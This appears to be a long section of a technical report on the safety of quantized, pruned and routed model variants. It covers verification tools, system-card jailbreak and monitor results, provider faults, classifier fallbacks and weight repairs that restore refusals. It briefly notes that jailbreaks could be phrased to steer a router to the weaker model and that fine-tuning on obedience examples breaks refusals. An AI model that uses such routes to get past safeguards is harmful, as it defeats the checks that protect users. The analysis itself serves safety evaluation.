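*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents EQV, a verifier that reproduces the rounding used by PyTorch, a common program for building neural networks. Earlier tools handled only simplified kinds of rounding, so their proofs didn't strictly apply to a network that PyTorch had quantized. EQV searches quickly for counterexamples, calculates upper and lower limits for every unit, and uses an exact method for the cases that remain.

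They tested EQV on MNIST classifiers, allowing up to 30 minutes per image. The table shows the share of images for which EQV reached each result.

| Hidden units | Permitted change per pixel | Proven robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 16 | 33% | 57% | 8% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 200 | 16 | 7% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
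| 1,024 | 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

The results for 100 units add up to 98%, probably because the network misread the other 2% of images even before any change. The largest network was the most accurate, at 98.33%, but EQV could prove it robust on only 16% of images at a permitted change of 8. Most of the rest were undecided, which is not evidence that the network fails on them, but a selector that requires a proof would still have to reject the variant for the regions around those images.

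Giving EQV more time helped little. At a permitted change of 4, with a limit of five minutes per image, it took 104 seconds to handle 100 images for the smallest network and about two hours for the largest, where it left 15 images undecided. Raising the limit to 30 minutes reduced that to 11. At a permitted change of 8, the longer limit reduced the number of undecided images only from 87 to 82.

Quantization lets a network run with less memory and computation, but probably makes it harder to verify. Verifying ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to individual bits. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than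 NP-complete ones.

Huang and colleagues also compared the robustness of four networks before and after quantization. The originals resisted small changes to images better, while the quantized copies seemed to resist large ones better. However, when the verifier could not reach a verdict on an image, the comparison counted it as successful resistance, and this happened more often with the quantized copies. Their apparent advantage could therefore come partly from the verifier's failure to find attacks.

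### Bounding the difference between two networks

Analysing two networks separately gives a poor estimate of t. In the opening section's example, rounding changed a weight from 0.62 to 0.65. If the input to that weight can be anything from 0 to 10, the original product lies between 0 and 6.2 and the rounded one between 0 and 6.5. From these ranges alone, the two products could differ by as much as 6.5. But both networks receive the same input, so the real difference is 0.03 times that input, or at most 0.3.

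ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools from 2020, use this fact to follow both networks layer by layer. Li, Song and Li (2026) explain the calculation in *SimCert*. If W and b are a layer's weights and constants in the original, and W′ and b′ those in the copy, the difference before the ReLU step is

new difference = (W − W′) × original's values + W′ × earlier difference + (b − b′)

The first term is the error that this layer's changed weights add, and the second is the error passed on from earlier layers. At each ReLU, the tool must account for units that are on in one network and off in the other. ReluDiff handles these cases with fixed numerical ranges, while NeuroDiff uses limits that vary with the input, which gives a smaller t.

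Both tools assume that the two networks have the same structure, so they work for quantization but not directly for pruning. Li, Song and Li solve this by putting each pruned unit back with its output fixed at zero. The padded network produces the same outputs as the pruned one, and each of its units has a counterpart in the unpruned network.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

When the copy needs a new proof, the old one can still save work. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) turns earlier proofs about a network into templates for later proofs about the same network. A template describes a set of values in the middle of the network that are known to lead to the right answer. If all the values a later proof must cover fall within that set, the verifier can stop there. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural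 Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extends the idea to quantized and pruned copies. Its method verified them up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, an established verifier.

Templates don't always save time, because creating and checking them also takes work. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that careless reuse can hurt performance. Their tool, FastCert, chooses which layers get templates and uses none if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing method of reuse. In one test with 750,000 questions about ten images, the existing method achieved a speed-up of only 1.02 with a simple type of analysis, compared with 1.40 for FastCert.

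Li and Li's system, MUC-G4, reuses the contradictions that the verifier found in the original network. It works in four steps:

1. Verify the original. Whenever a combination of on and off units makes a counterexample impossible, record that combination.
2. Remove every unit that the contradiction doesn't need. Li and Li call the remainder a minimal unsat core.
3. Check each core again with the compressed network's weights. If it still gives a contradiction, skip every combination that contains it.
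4. Search the remaining combinations in the usual way.

In MUC-G4's example, three units have eight on/off combinations, but the first unit being off is enough for a contradiction. That condition is the core, and checking it once rules out all four combinations that include it. Reusing cores is safe because MUC-G4 checks each one again before relying on it. A core that no longer holds adds to the running time but can't produce a false proof.

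Li and Li tested quantization on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units and maps five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, to one of five instructions. They tested pruning by removing 20% of the connections from eight MNIST classifiers with up to 200 hidden units. They measured the share of each old proof's cores that still held after compression.

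| | Quantized ACAS Xu | Pruned MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Cores that still held | At least 95% in 94.2% of cases | At least 80% in 47.2% of cases |
| Lowest results | 90–95% in 5.8% of cases | Below 20% in 16.7% of cases |
| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously undecided cases solved | 34.2% | 19.0% |

Li and Li explain the difference by whether units switch between on and off. Quantization changes each weight slightly and keeps every connection, so most units stay in the same state and the old contradictions still hold. Pruning can change a unit's sum much more, depending on which connection it removes. For the five weights in the opening section, with inputs of 1, −1, 1, 0 and −1, rounding all five changed the sum by 0.15. Removing a single weight can change it by as little as 0.03 or as much as 0.62 when the weight removed is one of those sizes. This may also be why some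 pruned networks kept nearly all their cores and others almost none.

The quantized and pruned networks had different tasks, sizes and properties, so their results can't be compared directly. A fair test would quantize and prune the same networks. The speed-ups are relative to Li and Li's own basic verifier, not to the fastest tools available. MUC-G4 gave little or no benefit in many cases where the compressed network had a counterexample, and it was much slower than starting from scratch in three of the pruned cases.

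A pruned network can be easier to verify than the original, even though the original's proof no longer applies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that pruning increased the share of images on which a verifier could certify a correct answer, by up to 24.5% for networks trained on attacks. A pruned network has fewer connections and often fewer units that can be either on or off, so the verifier can compute tighter bounds. But the researchers usually retrained the networks as they pruned them, so a network pruned after training may not show the same gain.

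### Certifying most of the region

A worst-case bound must allow for the most extreme input in the region, however rare. SimCert, a method by Li, Song and Li, instead certifies that the outputs of two networks differ by no more than ε on at least a share γ of the region. It finds two simple functions that enclose the difference between the networks, then treats the input as random and calculates how often those functions could leave the permitted range.

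One of their examples has a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks' outputs is at least 0.09x − 0.45 and at most 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit ε on its size is 0.5. The upper bound never exceeds 0.43. The lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, which happens for 22.2% of inputs. The networks therefore stay within the limit for at least 77.8% of inputs.

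Such a direct calculation is impractical with thousands of inputs, so SimCert uses a general inequality. An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's, which also considers the variance, or how widely the values usually spread. If M is the largest possible distance from the average and σ² is the variance, the chance of exceeding the average by at least d is at most

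exp(−d² / (2σ² + 2Md/3))

A smaller variance gives a smaller chance of exceeding the limit, which helps because a compressed network usually stays close to its original. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within the limit, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Both are far below the true minimum of 77.8%, so a low certified share doesn't mean that the networks differ often.

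Li, Song and Li also compared the methods on a pruned classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network has five layers of 2,048 units. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and measured each method's certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which it could still certify similarity. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Pruned | Permitted difference ε | Worst case (NeuroDiff) | 99.99% (PROVEN) | 99.99% (SimCert) |
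|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing exceptions for 0.01% of the region increased the radius by 9% to 20% over the worst-case method. The radius is larger for 15% pruning than for 10% only because ε is also larger. These certificates concern similarity, so a developer still needs the transfer rule to draw conclusions about decisions. With ε = 0.12, the rule requires the original to have a certified margin above 0.24. With a 99.99% certificate, the conclusion then holds for 99.99% of the region.

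Whether 0.01% is acceptable depends on how the inputs arise. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second produces 180,000 an hour. If those were random draws from the region, up to 18 an hour could fall outside the certificate, though the model might still get many of them right. But an attacker could search for exactly these exceptions, so the smaller worst-case radius is the relevant one for protection against attacks.

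### Why these proofs don't cover refusal

A verifier needs both the region and the property as formulas. This is possible for a collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and for some questions of fairness. Giacobbe and colleagues examined a network that predicts students' mathematics grades and calculated the largest gap it could produce between two students who differ only in gender. The gap grew as the number of bits fell. The verifier could cover every possible pair because the network's output is a number and the students have a fixed list of attributes.

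Nobody has a comparable formula for "every harmful request" or "a refusal". A developer could define a region as one harmful request plus all versions with certain words replaced by synonyms, but people can rephrase a request in many other ways. The output is also free text, which human labellers and judge models classify differently, as they did in Kaya's experiments. A developer could instead define the property by a guard model's score, but the proof would then inherit the guard's mistakes, and the verifier would have to analyse both models together.

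A developer could try to prove a narrower property, such as that a reply begins with a certain refusal word. For a single prompt at a temperature of 0, the developer can check this by running each variant, so the transfer rule saves no work. The rule would help only if it covered a large region of prompts. Even then, the proof would cover only the first token, and a model can begin with "I can't" and still go on to help. Each later token requires another pass through the network with a longer text.

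Model size is another obstacle. The largest classifier that Huang and colleagues verified has about 670,000 weights, and SimCert's CIFAR-10 network has about 23 million, while the smaller model in the opening phone example has 1 billion. The difficulty of verification also grows much faster than the number of weights, as EQV's undecided cases show.

Two of the 2026 studies remove smaller obstacles. SimCert handles pruned networks and gives probabilistic guarantees instead of worst-case ones, but Li, Song and Li leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work. Li, Liu and colleagues extend exact methods beyond ReLU and add a method with adjustable precision for smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in modern networks. But their MNIST benchmark has 96 hidden units, and the property they prove is still that an image keeps its label.

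For now, these methods suit the small, well-specified parts of a system, such as a controller or an image classifier that has to run at several precisions. For a chat model's refusals, developers have to rely on statistical tests of each variant, which can put a likely upper bound on the failure rate but can't rule out failures.

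## What deployed services disclose about their variants

People who use a commercial chat service can't examine its variants the way Kaya or Xu and colleagues examined open models, so they depend on what the company publishes. The most detailed documents are system cards, in which a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Some companies also publish a postmortem after a fault to explain what went wrong. For both, the company usually chooses and runs the tests and decides which results to publish. Outsiders rarely check the results and can't see which server or numerical precision produced an answer.

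### GPT-5 and its router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a family of models that share one product name.

| Variant | When it answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Most questions in ChatGPT |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder problems, or when the user asks for more thought |
| gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini | After the user reaches a usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | When a developer selects it |
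| gpt-5-thinking-pro | When a user selects a setting with parallel computing |

A router chooses between the first two based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct. As with the selectors for open models, none of the listed signals measures safety.

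To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had another model judge whether each output was safe. The table shows the published rates converted to unsafe outputs per 1,000.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 5 | 66 | 13 |
| Violence | 1 | 52 | 52 |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 1 | 22 | 22 |
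| Sexual content | 5 | 33 | 7 |

For non-violent crime, the safe-output rates were 0.995 and 0.934, so the fast model failed about 13 times as often. With a threshold of 90% safe outputs and a margin of 2 percentage points, it would meet the threshold but exceed the margin in all four categories.

The largest ratios are the least certain. A printed rate of 0.999 can mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5 unsafe outputs per 1,000, so the true ratio for violence could be anywhere between 34 and 105. For non-violent crime, rounding leaves a range of only 12 to 15. The results table doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't work out the sampling error.

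In this test, OpenAI compared each of the two models with its predecessor, not with the other model, and found gpt-5-main close to GPT-4o, the earlier fast model. That comparison shows whether an update made the product less safe, but a user also needs to know what changes when the router picks the other model. Because the router responds to the wording of a request, someone could try to phrase a jailbreak so that the fast model answers it.

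OpenAI put the standard safety results for the mini and nano models in an appendix. The main text reports some tests of gpt-5-thinking-mini, and these don't support the idea that a smaller model is always less safe. On difficult prompts written by biosafety specialists, 93.6% of its outputs were safe, compared with 92.1% for the full model. On a second set, based on real traffic, the rates were 96.8% for mini and 95.7% for the full model.

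The mini model was also better at some cyberattacks. In a simulated network, it completed one of five attack scenarios without help, in two of 30 attempts, while gpt-5-thinking completed none. OpenAI suggests that the full model did worse because its attempts were typically shorter. OpenAI still judged the mini model to be below its threshold for high cyber risk, but a developer could be wrong to assume that the smaller model is less capable of cyberattacks.

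For health questions, the router's choice can matter more than the usage limit. On a set of difficult health conversations, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 46.2%. Its mini version scored about 6 points lower, at 40.3%, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, scored about 21 points lower, at 25.5%.

More than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, but OpenAI organized this work around gpt-5-thinking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute also examined that model. Most of the outside evidence is therefore about the model with the best jailbreak results, while a different model answers most questions. METR also based its conclusions partly on background information from OpenAI that it couldn't fully check.

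### Reusing safety results for another setting

The pro setting runs gpt-5-thinking with parallel computing, which generally means that the model works on several attempts at once and the system turns them into one answer. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests in this setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". This assumes that the pro setting gives unsafe answers to about the same share of prompts as gpt-5-thinking does.

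Whether that is true depends on how the system turns several attempts into one answer, which the card doesn't describe. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each prompt, and 0.5% of all attempts are unsafe. The table shows the share of final answers that are unsafe under three invented rules. In the middle column, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, whatever the prompt. In the last column, the model's attempts are always unsafe on the same 0.5% of prompts and never on the others.

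| Rule for the final answer | Failures occur at random | The same prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an attempt at random | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pick an unsafe attempt if there is one | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Pick a safe attempt if there is one | Almost 0% | 0.5% |

The second row comes from 1 − 0.995⁸ = 3.9%. No company would choose that rule on purpose, but a system that selects the most detailed attempt could come close to it, because an answer to a harmful request is usually more detailed than a refusal. A system that takes a majority vote across attempts would tend to suppress rare failures.

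OpenAI's assumption has some support, because the pro setting uses the same weights as gpt-5-thinking and so has had the same safety training. OpenAI's monitors for biological threats also cover it. But shared weights don't guarantee the same behaviour. Latif and colleagues found that turning thinking on changed the share of unsafe answers from the same Qwen3 models. OpenAI also tested the pro setting for biological capability, because parallel computing can improve performance on some tests and gpt-5-thinking was already close to the company's threshold for high risk. The pro setting's unsafe answers may be more useful to an attacker even if they are no more frequent.

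A direct test would send the same jailbreak prompts to both settings and calculate the paired shift. It would also need to run the ordinary setting twice to show how many labels change by chance. Prompts on which the model sometimes fails would be the most informative, since the two settings can hardly differ on prompts that the model always or never handles safely.

OpenAI also reused earlier results for its biology monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI took both from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and did not test them again for GPT-5. In the earlier tests, the second monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content on difficult examples. GPT-5's answers could be harder or easier to classify, especially because OpenAI trained it to give safe partial answers where a model might previously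 have refused.

External testing gives some evidence that the monitor also worked on GPT-5's answers. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 jailbreak reports, and OpenAI reviewed 60 examples from them. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI classed the other two as grading errors. This supports reusing the monitor for gpt-5-thinking against that kind of attack, although OpenAI did the review itself.

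OpenAI ran its tests of dangerous capabilities at a higher verbosity, or typical answer length, than developers could select. This is sensible for finding out how capable a model can be, but it doesn't show how safely the model behaves at the settings people can use.

### Faults and changed defaults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." If accurate, this rules out deliberately switching to a cheaper variant at busy times. But the same document describes three faults that changed Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

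| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Short requests went to servers configured for texts of a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August |
| Corrupted output | Unlikely tokens sometimes became likely, such as Thai words in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| Faulty token selection | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of the choice | Haiku 3.5 and possibly others, from late August |

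The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As with variant C in the opening section, the share of traffic affected understated the effect on particular users.

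The third fault began with numerical precision. Claude calculates token probabilities at 16 bits, but the software converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as most likely, and the calculation sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. When its engineers replaced the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a different fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method gave completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes.

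A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, and its size usually depends on traffic. Traffic could therefore affect the answers through this fault, though Anthropic did not intend that. Unlike ordinary rounding, the fault could also overturn a clear refusal, because the model can't pick a token that the fault has removed, even if it was by far the most likely. Anthropic describes the effect on quality but gives no refusal rates from before and during the faults, so readers can't tell whether any safeguards weakened.

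Anthropic's usual checks, which include safety evaluations, had not caught the problems. The company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, that its evaluations were noisy and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. It promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. Developers cannot test in advance a variant that exists only because of a fault, so these measures would have a better chance of catching one.

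In spring 2026, deliberate changes also made Claude Code worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and users could adjust the setting, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

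The company made two other changes that left the weights alone:

- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

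None of the three changes would have shown up in a safety report that identifies a variant by its weights. They may have increased or decreased refusals, as switching between thinking modes did. Anthropic reports only their effect on the quality of the work. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text.

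### Claude Fable 5, where the switch is a safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system that switches models when a request may be dangerous, rather than when resources are short. According to the launch announcement, classifiers look for requests involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the requests they flag. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag harmless requests, and it argues that an answer from Opus is better for those users than a refusal.

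At launch, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average doesn't describe biologists' sessions well, because Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

With this design, the safety of the whole service depends partly on the fallback. If the classifiers catch a share d of harmful requests, Opus helps with a share f of those, and Fable helps with a share m of the ones they miss, the share that gets harmful help is

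d × f + (1 − d) × m

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers catch 98% of harmful requests and send them to Opus, which helps with 5% of them, while Fable helps with 20% of the rest. Opus then helps with 4.9% of all harmful requests and Fable with 0.4%, or 5.3% in total. If the service blocked flagged requests instead, only the 0.4% would remain. Help from a weaker model may do less damage, but the example shows why a company needs to publish results for the fallback as well as for the classifiers.

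Anthropic ran some of its cyberattack evaluations with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable made no progress on the attacks in that mode. This shows that the classifiers kept Fable from helping when no one tried to evade them, but not how much Opus would have helped a user. A separate alignment assessment, which is more informative about the fallback, found similarly low levels of deception and cooperation with misuse in Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

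Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, offered to a small group of approved users with some safeguards removed. Anthropic inferred Fable's alignment from its tests of Mythos. This inference is easier to justify than OpenAI's assumption about the pro setting, because removing an outside classifier doesn't change how the model produces an answer. However, the inference doesn't cover sessions in which Opus takes over.

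Developers who build Fable into their own products have to turn the fallback on for each request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain how it works:

1. If a classifier blocks a request and the developer has not set a fallback, the service returns a refusal.
2. If the developer has set one, Opus answers, and the response names Opus as the model.
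3. Later messages in the conversation can go straight to Opus.
4. If Opus is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit, the service returns a refusal and recommends trying Opus again.

The last step is a good example of a safe response to a shortage. If the server is busy, the user may get no answer, but the service doesn't send the flagged request back to Fable.

The switch is sometimes hard to see. Anthropic promises to tell users whenever it happens, but another company's app shows it only if the app's developers pass the information on. When a classifier blocks a streamed answer before the first word, the stream contains no sign of the switch. Later turns in a conversation that has already moved to Opus also lack a marker. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record at the end of each response, which lists every model involved.

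A classifier can also stop Fable mid-answer. The service then keeps the part the user has already seen, and Opus continues from there. This resembles the forced start in Kaya's experiments, and tests in which Opus writes the whole answer don't cover this case.

Developers can create further variants by changing the fallback's settings, for example by turning off its reasoning, raising its token limit or choosing a faster mode.

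By August, the system behind the name Fable 5 had changed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) names a newer model, Opus 5, as the fallback and announces a retrained biology classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable now handles most everyday health questions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still generally catch dangerous requests, but gives no rate. A safety test from June therefore applies to a different classifier and fallback model.

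Fallbacks also complicate comparisons between companies' models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, OpenAI left out nine tasks on which Fable had used a fallback. Excluding those tasks is reasonable for comparing the two models, but customers who buy access to Fable also get the fallback's answers.

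### System cards in late 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI was using a single card for GPT-5.6 to cover three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapts the safeguards to each model's abilities. A developer who switches between them therefore can't assume that the safeguards outside the model stay the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers Astra, which OpenAI offers for the hardest projects, and Sol, for everyday work. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models reached OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached the high level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had worsened and adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. The separate ratings are useful to anyone who switches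 between Astra and Sol, but they measure capabilities, and a user also needs to know how often each model refuses.

A card can change after its release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, to its card for GPT-6 Astra. It also corrected Astra's results on a health test that day, because it had run the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. Making such a correction is good practice, but the error shows that even the developer can measure a different variant from the one it intended.

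Some published rates cover only one layer of protection. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or all but 466 in a million. The estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards and is based on the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model. Because it is an average over ordinary traffic, it is a poor guide to the results for someone who sends only harmful requests.

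Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports tests without the extra safeguards of the live service. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with harmless security tasks and with tasks that could serve harmless or malicious purposes. These tests help compare variants, because an outside filter could hide a difference between them, but they don't show how often a harmful answer would reach a user.

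Effort and speed settings create more variants. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, defaults to high effort, and offers a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. Because users can't turn reasoning off, Anthropic has one fewer variant to test, but the other effort levels and the fast mode still need their own test results. Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days that November, and customers who switch between them to save money also need results for each one.

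Numerical precision is the largest gap in what these companies disclose. They don't give the weight precision or cache format for any of the safety rates quoted from them. Xu and colleagues found that the cache format alone can change how often a model refuses, so a reader would need to know whether the tested model and the live service used the same format. An outside tester can send the same prompts every week and look for changes, but a changed answer could come from a different precision, a different chip or ordinary sampling, and the tester cannot tell which.

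## Repairs after compression and external guard models

If a 4-bit copy of a model fails its refusal test, the developer can stop the selector from picking it, but this may leave a phone with little memory without a usable variant. In that case, the developer can try to restore refusals by changing the copy's weights, or add a guard model that screens requests and replies. A repaired copy usually needs no extra energy per request, but the repair applies to only one set of weights. A guard model can screen several variants, but it uses memory and energy that the device is already short of.

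### Patching a quantized copy

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repaired copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that they had quantized with four methods. AWQ compresses a finished model without further training, while AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train it on example conversations to limit the loss of quality. For this training, Chen and colleagues used ten harmless conversations, ten that teach obedience without containing anything toxic, or ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

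The table gives attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, for the 4-bit copies. Before quantization, the rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

| Model and method | Harmless examples | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama, LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama, QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
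| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

The training examples probably caused most of the damage in the last two columns, since Llama's 8-bit copies were nearly as bad, at 65% to 83%. The test for the obedience column also included an instruction to obey the user absolutely, which would raise attack success by itself.

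The repair has four steps:

1. Give a set of prompts to the original model and the quantized copy. Mark the original's answers as preferred and the copy's as rejected.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the answers. Ignore the sign, average over the prompts and select the 60% of weights with the highest scores.
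3. Train the copy to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Change only the selected weights, and repeat the selection every 1,000 training steps.
4. Round the resulting correction to the copy's number format and add it to the copy's weights.

Chen and colleagues report attack success for the repaired copies as increases over the original model. The table below adds those increases to the original model's rates. The unrepaired figures in the top two rows match those for the LLM-QAT copies, and the bottom row comes from a test with 100 harmful examples instead of ten.

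| Examples | Llama, before → after repair | Gemma, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 16.9% → 1.8% | 20.7% → 10.1% |
| Obedience | 82.9% → 13.6% | 68.4% → 14.7% |
| Harmful | 92.6% → 13.9% | 75.9% → 11.0% |

With harmless examples, both repaired copies come within 2 percentage points of their originals. After training on harmful examples, the repaired Llama copy still answers about 14 in 100 harmful requests, compared with fewer than one in 100 for the original.

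In a separate test on Llama, the repair lowered attack success to 1.6% for LLM-QAT and 2.4% for QLoRA. Ordinary DPO, which does not select weights, did about as well (1.5% and 2.4%) but took 9.6 and 3.8 GPU hours, compared with 1.2 for the repair.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the selected weights at 16 bits. Across six sampling settings, attacks on Llama succeeded an average of 24.6% of the time before quantization, 36.4% with ordinary 4-bit AWQ and 25.0% with the selected weights kept at 16 bits. If they used their default share of 60%, the copy would average 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4) and might not fit into the memory that made a 4-bit copy necessary.

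They measured the cost in usefulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The original Llama scored 6.65.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The repair didn't reduce usefulness by this measure, since the repaired copy scored higher than the original. Chen and colleagues select weights partly to protect usefulness, but the copy was most useful when they updated all of them. The clearer benefit of selecting weights is shorter training time. MT-Bench doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a developer would have to check separately whether the repair made the copy too cautious.

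### Adding safety to the compression objective

A developer can also try to prevent the damage during compression. Many quantization methods choose their settings so that the copy's outputs stay close to the original's, and they treat a changed refusal like any other change. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a safety term. Their method, CAQ, compares the copy with both the finished chat model and the pre-trained model from which developers made it, before any safety training. It minimizes

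loss = KL(chat ‖ copy) − α × KL(pre-trained ‖ copy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's token probabilities are from another model's, and is zero if they are identical. The first term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

An invented example with only three possible tokens shows the effect of the safety term.

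| Model (invented) | Opens a refusal | Opens an answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pre-trained | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Copy X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Copy Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both copies have a divergence of 0.028 from the chat model, so an objective with only the first term would rate them equally. But X has moved towards the pre-trained model's tendency to answer. Its divergence from that model is 0.233, compared with 0.395 for Y. The full loss is lower for Y (−0.268) than for X (−0.146), so CAQ selects Y.

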